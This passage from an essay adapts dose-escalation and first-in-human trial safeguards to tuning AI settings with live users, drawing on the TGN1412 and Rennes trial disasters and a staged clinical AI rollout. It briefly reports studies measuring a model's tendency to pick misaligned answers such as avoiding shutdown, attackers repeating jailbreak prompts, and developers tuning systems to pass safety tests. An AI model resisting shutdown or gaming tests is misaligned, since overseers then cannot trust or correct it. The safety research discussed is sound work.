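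Dose-finding designs assume that harm rises with the dose, so the higher of two settings is the more dangerous. With one dial, one of any two settings is always higher. With two dials, one setting is higher on both dials in only half of random pairs. With ten dials, one setting is higher on all ten in only one pair in 512, so the assumption gives almost no help. Ten dials with five levels each also have nearly 10 million combinations, compared with 25 in the two-drug designs described earlier.

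A large search also gives unsafe settings more chances to pass by luck. Suppose the limit is 1 per cent and a developer tests 50 settings, each with a true harm rate of 2 per cent. Each has a 6 per cent chance of getting through 137 trials without harm, so about three will pass. The error comes from judging each setting separately with a flat prior. In a model that linked the settings, harm at the other 47 would count as evidence against those three. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) raises the related possibility that developers have tuned a system to pass such a test before the official run.

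Jones and colleagues tested one way to handle a very large set of system prompts, which have no natural order. They generated 100,000 prompts for assistants in fields such as sales and medicine. Under each prompt, they measured how likely a model was to choose a misaligned answer to a multiple-choice question, such as one that would help it avoid being shut down. They then used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it was 14 points in the cases where a developer most needs a forecast, when no prompt in the sample had made the misaligned answer more likely than not.

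This kind of forecast doesn't identify the dangerous prompts. It also assumes that later prompts are random draws from the same source, which is no longer true once an optimiser starts choosing prompts for their benefits.

### Sudden changes

A smooth model fails when harm jumps, as it did in some of the steering experiments. Allowing for jumps in the prior makes the model more realistic but limits what the developer can learn. If there is a 10 per cent chance of a dangerous jump at each new strength, clean results at lower strengths can never bring the next strength's excess probability below 0.1. EWOC's usual bound would still allow each step, and over five steps the chance of meeting a jump would be 41 per cent. A 30 per cent chance per step would exceed the bound, so the search could never move up.

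Rewording a prompt can also make the risk of harm jump. Angell and colleagues had a language model reword harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the original wording had less than a one in a million chance of getting a harmful reply from Microsoft's Phi-4, while the worst rewording had a 19 per cent chance. A GP that treated these two prompts as neighbours would have made a wrong prediction with high confidence.

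A known limit on steepness, one of the repairs described earlier, would rule out jumps, but nobody appears to have established one for a language model. Lee's decision trees handled unexpected curve shapes well in simulations, but they can't show what happens at an untried setting.

### Users who differ and users who attack

An overall harm rate can hide a group that faces much more risk. Suppose 1 per cent of users are vulnerable and suffer harm in 5 per cent of conversations, while for everyone else the rate is 1 in 10,000. The overall rate is 0.06 per cent, which passes a limit of 0.1 per cent, yet vulnerable users face 50 times that limit. To check this group separately, the developer would need about 1,400 conversations with its members without harm, or roughly 140,000 conversations in all. In simulated drug trials, SAFE-T protected a more sensitive group, but it used information about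 which patients belonged to that group, and an AI developer often can't identify the vulnerable users.

Angell and colleagues used 30 per cent of their 7,725 reworded requests to predict the highest risk among the rest, and the predictions were close. However, they split the requests at random, so most of the original requests probably had rewordings in both parts. The highest risk would be harder to predict for new users with new kinds of request.

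Attackers violate a more basic assumption, that the trials are a fair sample of future use. An attacker looks for the worst prompt and can send it repeatedly. If a prompt has a 1 in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, 10,000 attempts have a 63 per cent chance of producing at least one. The harm rate depends on how hard attackers try, and data from ordinary users don't measure that. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) also warns that jailbreaks can make catastrophic failures much more common than tests suggest.

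Developers can look for such prompts with automated attacks, and Jones and colleagues used their forecasts to decide which of two attacking models should get more computing time. They chose correctly 63 per cent of the time, and 79 per cent when the difference between the two was very large. Always picking the more common winner would have been correct 54 per cent of the time. But they did not test attackers who adapt to the target model's defences. A developer could also count a whole attack, including all its attempts, as one trial, instead of a single conversation. The limit would then apply to the share of attacks that succeed, though only for attackers as skilled as those in the test.

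### Updates that make old results stale

After every update to a model, the developer must decide how much its old results still count. Suppose a setting has just passed a limit of 1 in 10,000 with 13,900 clean trials, and the developer is 90 per cent sure that an update has left the harm rate unchanged. If the developer assumes that any change would make the setting unsafe, the probability that the harm rate exceeds the limit rises from 0.25 to about 0.33, and the setting no longer passes.

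The number of new trials needed depends on how much a bad update could raise the harm rate. If the flat prior describes the rate after a bad update, about 60 clean trials are enough, because most of the rates it allows are high enough for harm to show up quickly. If a bad update would raise the rate to 1 in 1,000, it takes about 1,200 clean trials. A developer who worries only about dramatic failures could therefore miss a tenfold increase in harm.

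Stenger and colleagues treat safe Bayesian optimisation and optimisation under changing conditions as separate variants, so a developer who needs both would have to combine them. Zhao and colleagues take a more direct approach for self-driving cars, putting a joint prior on the failure rates before and after a change. The assessor then states the probability that the new version is at least as safe as the old one. Zhao and colleagues also warn against judging safety by extending a trend, such as the falling number of times that human drivers have to take over. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that reliability doesn't always improve from one version to the next, and concludes that every new version needs some road testing of its own.

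## Adding the safeguards that surround the statistical rule

Before anyone has taken a drug, the excess probability of every dose comes only from the prior. Later it also depends on which events doctors notice and count as harm. Trial teams therefore add safeguards that can protect people when the prior is wrong or the records are incomplete.

### Protection that needs no model

The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on strategies to identify and mitigate risks* (2017) is the main European advice on these safeguards for first trials in humans. The starting dose comes from laboratory and animal studies. Companies usually find the exposure that caused no harm in the most relevant species, calculate the human dose that would produce the same exposure, and divide that dose by a safety factor. If they are unsure how well the animal results apply to people, they can instead base the starting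 dose on the smallest dose they expect to have any biological effect.

At each new dose, one person takes the drug before the rest of the cohort, a practice called sentinel dosing. Doctors observe that person for a period that suits the drug and review the results before treating anyone else. A committee then reviews the whole cohort's results and records its decision in writing before the dose goes up.

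Trials in healthy volunteers also have fixed stopping rules. Dosing stops after one serious adverse reaction, such as one that puts someone in hospital, or after two people in a cohort have severe reactions, which keep them from everyday activities. These rules are far stricter than an overdose limit in a cancer trial, which may allow DLTs in a third of patients. The European Medicines Agency considers it inappropriate to look for a maximum tolerated dose in healthy volunteers.

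Sentinel dosing works best against harm that affects almost everyone. Suppose six people are due to take a dose, and the trial stops as soon as one has a serious reaction. The table shows the average number of people who would have a serious reaction, assuming reactions always appear during the waiting period.

| Chance of a serious reaction | All six at once | One person, then five | One at a time |
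|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 10% | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.47 |

A single sentinel spares five people out of six when the risk is 100 per cent. It makes little difference when the risk is 10 per cent, and the team then has to rely on small cohorts and the overdose rule.

### Six infusions in an hour

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells. The German company TeGenero had developed it, and a contractor, Parexel, ran the trial at Northwick Park Hospital in London. The Royal Statistical Society's *Report of the Working Party on Statistical Issues in First-in-Man studies* (2007) reports that the first infusion was at 08:00 and the others followed at ten-minute intervals. By 09:00 six men had received the drug. The other two got a placebo.

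Symptoms began one to two hours after infusion, so the last of the six received his dose around when the first could be expected to fall ill. By midnight all six needed intensive care. They survived, but one lost his fingers and toes, according to Pharmaceutical Technology.

The starting dose was 500 times lower than a dose that had proved safe in animals, but it did not protect the men because the drug had an effect in people that the animal tests had not revealed. Waiting longer after dosing the first man would probably have spared the other five.

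The people who approved the trial knew that the drug might cause a dangerous release of immune chemicals. An expert had told the ethics committee that the risk was low but could not be completely ruled out. Neither the committee nor the regulator's medical assessor questioned the ten-minute gaps. The regulator later confirmed that Parexel had followed the approved protocol, so the fault lay in the protocol.

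The British government appointed a group of experts under Gordon Duff, a professor of molecular medicine, to investigate. Day (2006) reported in *Duff's report calls for changes in way drugs are tested* that the group's final report made 22 recommendations. Pharmafile's *Tighter safeguards proposed for high-risk clinical trials* reported that the group had already proposed, in its interim report, that trials like this one give the first dose to one person and leave enough time for reactions to develop. The Royal Statistical Society added that every protocol should justify the interval between participants.

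### The morning dose in Rennes

Ten years later, in Rennes, the contractor Biotrial was testing BIA 10-2474 for the Portuguese company Bial. The drug blocks an enzyme that breaks down one of the body's cannabis-like chemicals. Volunteers had taken single doses of up to 100 mg, and other groups had then taken 10 or 20 mg a day for ten days. The next group was to take 50 mg a day.

On the fifth day, Sunday 10 January 2016, one of the six people on the drug in that group developed blurred vision and a severe headache, and went to hospital that evening. His condition worsened overnight. At about eight the next morning, Biotrial gave the other five their sixth dose. The official French inquiry, *Enquête sur des incidents graves* (d'Autume and Duhamel, 2016), found that nobody at Biotrial had asked how the man was before giving those doses. He was in a coma by late morning and died on 17 January.

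Four of the other five were in hospital by 12 January, and the fifth was admitted later as a precaution. According to *Examen des données cliniques et d'imagerie cérébrale des volontaires sains*, experts for the French medicines regulator (ANSM) concluded that the drug had clearly caused the illness in five of the six, but they could not determine how. The other five had already taken the drug for five days, so it isn't clear how much harm the sixth dose added.

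d'Autume and Duhamel identified three major failings:

- Biotrial continued dosing without finding out about the man in hospital.
- It did not tell the other volunteers about his condition or ask whether they still consented, although the consent form had promised them any significant new information.
- The companies did not inform the regulator until 14 January, three days after they had stopped the dosing.

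The protocol was legal but weak. It had no rule for stopping within a cohort, and its rules for stopping dose increases were very loose. Bird, Bailey and colleagues, in *Statistical issues in first-in-human studies on BIA 10-2474*, point out that one rule required severe reactions of the same kind in at least four people, and others required clinically significant changes in at least six, although only six people in each cohort took the drug. If a dose caused a severe reaction in half of the people who took it, at least four out of six would have one only 34 per cent of the time. The current European threshold of two is much safer because it would be reached 89 per cent of the time.

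The choice of 50 mg was also poorly supported. The team did not yet have measurements of drug levels in the 20 mg group, which mattered because a drug builds up if the body removes it slowly. If the body removes half of the drug each day, a daily dose of 50 mg builds up towards 100 mg in the body, the highest single dose tested. If removing half takes two days, the amount approaches 171 mg. Bird and colleagues also report that 5 mg already blocked the target enzyme completely. If the drug worked only through that enzyme, higher doses could add risk but little benefit.

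An overdose rule would probably not have prevented the step to 50 mg. Two volunteers on 10 mg had each had double vision twice, but the companies' safety committee judged this unrelated to the drug, so a model would have had few or no reactions to learn from. In the rViscumin trial, a committee's reclassification of a DLT led to a higher recommended dose, and such reclassification is dangerous when the committee is wrong. Bial maintained that no safety measure in the earlier groups could have predicted the accident.

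### What changed in European guidance

European regulators issued their first guideline on such trials in 2007, after TGN1412. Bird and colleagues say that consultation weakened its provisions on the interval between doses. Regulators revised the guideline after Rennes.

| What happened | What the 2017 guideline recommends |
|---|---|
| Six people in London received the drug within an hour | One person takes each new dose first, unless the company can justify an exception |
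| The Rennes team chose 50 mg without drug levels from the 20 mg group | The team reviews the previous cohort's results first, though incomplete drug-level data may sometimes be enough |
| The Rennes protocol named no daily doses | The protocol gives the doses or the criteria for choosing them, and a maximum exposure |
| Severe reactions in three of six people would not have stopped an increase | One serious reaction or two severe ones stop dosing |
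| Biotrial gave the next dose without telling the other volunteers | The company tells participants about a safety problem before their next dose |
| The companies made the safety decisions themselves | The company considers adding independent experts |

The last recommendation is weak because a company can consider using outside experts and then decide not to. The rules on timing are firmer. A protocol may let the team extend a review, but shortening one always requires a formal amendment.

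### Releasing an AI system in stages

AI developers have similar tools. In a shadow run, a new version processes real inputs, but nobody sees or acts on its output. In a staged release, a small group of users gets the new version first. If the results meet stopping criteria set beforehand, the developer rolls back to the old version. Rollback is an advantage over drug trials, where doctors can't simply remove a drug from the body, but it can't recall an email that an agent has sent or undo the effects of advice that a user has followed.

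In *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards*, Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) catalogue many safeguards for general-purpose AI, including measures for release and monitoring. They deliberately leave open when a developer should use each one. The European drug guideline instead sets defaults, and a company must explain why it wants to depart from them.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes a careful release of AI Consult at Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi. The tool uses a language model to check a clinician's notes and decisions during a visit. It shows green if it finds no problem, yellow for advice and red for a safety concern that the clinician has to acknowledge. The clinician makes every final decision.

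The release went through several stages:

1. In February 2024 Penda introduced an earlier version that clinicians had to ask for feedback.
2. Its quality team audited 100 random cases. One lacked enough information to score, and the team found no unsafe advice in the other 99.
3. Staff tested the new version and tried to make it fail before clinicians used it.
4. On 30 January 2025, Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians at each of 15 clinics. For the other half it ran in shadow mode.
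5. The first month was for training and adjustments, and the main study period ran from 1 March to 18 April.

Throughout the release, Penda quickly reviewed any case in which a patient had an adverse event, and found none in which the tool's advice had directly caused harm.

The study covered nearly 40,000 visits. Independent doctors rated a random sample of 5,666 of them without knowing which clinicians had the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors, or about one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits. But the benefit to patients was less clear. In follow-up calls, 3.8 per cent of patients in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3 per cent in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. The calls reached fewer than 40 per cent of patients. OpenAI, whose model the tool used,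 funded the study and took part in the analysis.

The live release also revealed problems that earlier testing had missed. When many clinicians used the tool at once, its responses became too slow to be useful. In the first month, clinicians with the tool left almost as many red alerts unresolved as clinicians who never saw the alerts. A shadow run could not have revealed the second problem, because it doesn't measure how people respond to advice. Penda then sped up the tool and coached clinicians to use it.

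By the standards of a drug trial, the evidence before the release was thin. With the flat prior used earlier, 99 cases without unsafe advice leave a 5 per cent chance that the true rate is above 3 per cent. At more than 8,000 model calls a day, a 3 per cent rate would mean over 240 unsafe responses daily. The audit had also tested the earlier version, not the one Penda released. The clinicians were therefore an essential safeguard, and a system that acts without a person checking it would need a much smaller first step.

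### Who bears the risk

These safeguards reduce the harm from a search but can't eliminate it. Kimmelman (2012), in *A theoretical framework for early human studies*, argues that researchers running early trials need to learn which combination of dose, timing, patients and monitoring has a reasonable chance of working, and where that combination stops working. To find those boundaries, they have to give some people too little or too much of a drug.

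Leaving a boundary unexplored can also cause problems. Before the cancer drug cetuximab was approved, its developers tested it only in colorectal cancer patients whose tumours carried the protein it targets. Doctors later found that patients without the protein responded too, so nobody knew who should get this expensive drug. But Kimmelman accepts that some boundaries aren't worth finding, for instance when harm rises so steeply that crossing the limit would be unethical. An AI developer who already has a setting that works well may have no good reason to find out how much further it can go.

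Kimmelman also rejects the common argument that the risk is justified because participants might benefit from the treatment. In his view, a benefit to one patient can't make up for harm to another, so the risk has to be justified by what researchers learn from the trial. That risk can be considerable. He puts the chance of a drug-related death in a phase I cancer trial at 0.5 per cent.

Hey and Kimmelman (2014), in *The Risk-Escalation Model*, propose that researchers manage that risk with a maximin strategy, choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and apply it again with each new cohort and trial. As researchers learn more, they can rule out some of the worst outcomes and move towards doses that offer more benefit. The guardrail based on the worst plausible theory applies similar reasoning to single actions.

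The order in which people join a study can also affect how much risk it involves. Kimmelman discusses a cell therapy for spinal injuries that was first tested in recently injured patients, who might still have recovered a little without it. Testing it first in people with older injuries might have answered the basic safety questions with less risk. An AI developer could likewise begin with tasks where mistakes are easy to notice and correct, although the results may not apply to harder tasks or more vulnerable users.

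*Reprioritizing Risk and Benefit* objects that most people who join phase I cancer trials hope to benefit, yet slow escalation ensures that some will get doses too low to help them. This objection is serious when patients have few other options, but much weaker for most AI users, who can keep using the current version while others test the new one. The exception is when the current version is causing harm, because a slow search then exposes people to that harm for longer.

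Most AI users are more like healthy volunteers than cancer patients because they usually have no urgent need for the new setting. A harm rate of 20 or 30 per cent would therefore be hard to justify unless the harms were trivial. Yet AI users often have less protection than volunteers. A trial participant agrees to take part, knows that the drug is experimental and has doctors watching for symptoms. Someone using a chatbot may not know that its settings have changed, and bad advice may go unnoticed. The GPT-4o update reached all of ChatGPT's users within two days.

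Penda's study had approval from an ethics committee and several public authorities, but patients did not give specific consent to the AI tool. The committee decided that Penda's general consent form was enough, because the study used routine data and did not change the care patients would otherwise have received during the rollout. Patients agreed to the form in 78 per cent of eligible visits. The researchers left the other visits out of their analysis, but those patients presumably still saw clinicians who were using the tool, so the form gave patients control only over their data.

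A consent form doesn't guarantee informed consent in a drug trial. As far as the Royal Statistical Society could tell, nobody explicitly told the TGN1412 volunteers that only two of the eight would get a placebo. The Society recommends showing participants the whole design, except for who gets which treatment, and insuring healthy volunteers. An AI developer could offer the same terms to users who choose to join a test. Those users would probably be more confident and better informed than most users, so the developer should still expand the release gradually afterwards.

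Someone must also decide how much risk is acceptable. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that a company's safety team or management should not make this moral judgement alone, and that the decision should take account of what society finds acceptable. This matters most when the company gains from the search while its users bear the risk.

### A protocol on one page

The protocol below adapts these safeguards for a developer who wants to tune one setting with live users. This proposal is untested, and the developer should simulate all of it before use, including late reports and missed harm. It is not meant for settings that could cause irreversible harm.

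Some trial rules need adjusting for AI systems. Two severe reactions in a cohort of six are alarming, but a batch of 1,000 conversations would contain about ten minor harms if the true rate were exactly at a limit of 1 per cent. The developer should use simulations to set the threshold for minor harms, but stop after a single serious one. Updates also need their own rule. Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, warns that a new version of the underlying model can change how a product behaves even when the product's own code stays the same.

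| Item | What to fix in advance | Sign that it is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | The values to try, their order and the highest one allowed | Harm falls as the setting rises, or jumps between neighbouring values |
| Harm | A written definition, with separate limits for minor and serious harm | Reviewers find harm that fits no category |
| Monitor | How to measure its sensitivity and specificity at each value | Human checks of random outputs find more missed harm than expected |
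| Starting value | A value with a good live record, and the harm rate expected there | The first live results are worse than expected |
| Shadow run | How long it lasts, and which results would cancel the release | Failures appear in live use that the shadow run should have caught |
| First users | Who they are, how many, and how long to wait before adding more | Reports of harm arrive after the waiting period |
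| Next value | The cutoff on excess probability, and a ban on skipping values | A batch contains far more harm than the model predicted |
| Stopping | The number of harms of each kind that switches the new setting off automatically | The setting stays live after reaching that number |
| Rollback | A time limit for restoring the old version, and a plan for actions that can't be undone | A practice run takes too long |
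| Committee | Members from outside the team, who can stop the search but not loosen its limits | Members approve a step before the data arrive, or often reclassify harm as unrelated |
| Consent | What users learn beforehand, how they can leave and who should not take part | Users find out about the test only after something goes wrong |
| Reporting | Who informs users and regulators, and how quickly | People outside the company discover a problem first |
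| Updates | Which changes to the model, prompt or tools restart the tests | A fixed set of test questions starts to give different results |
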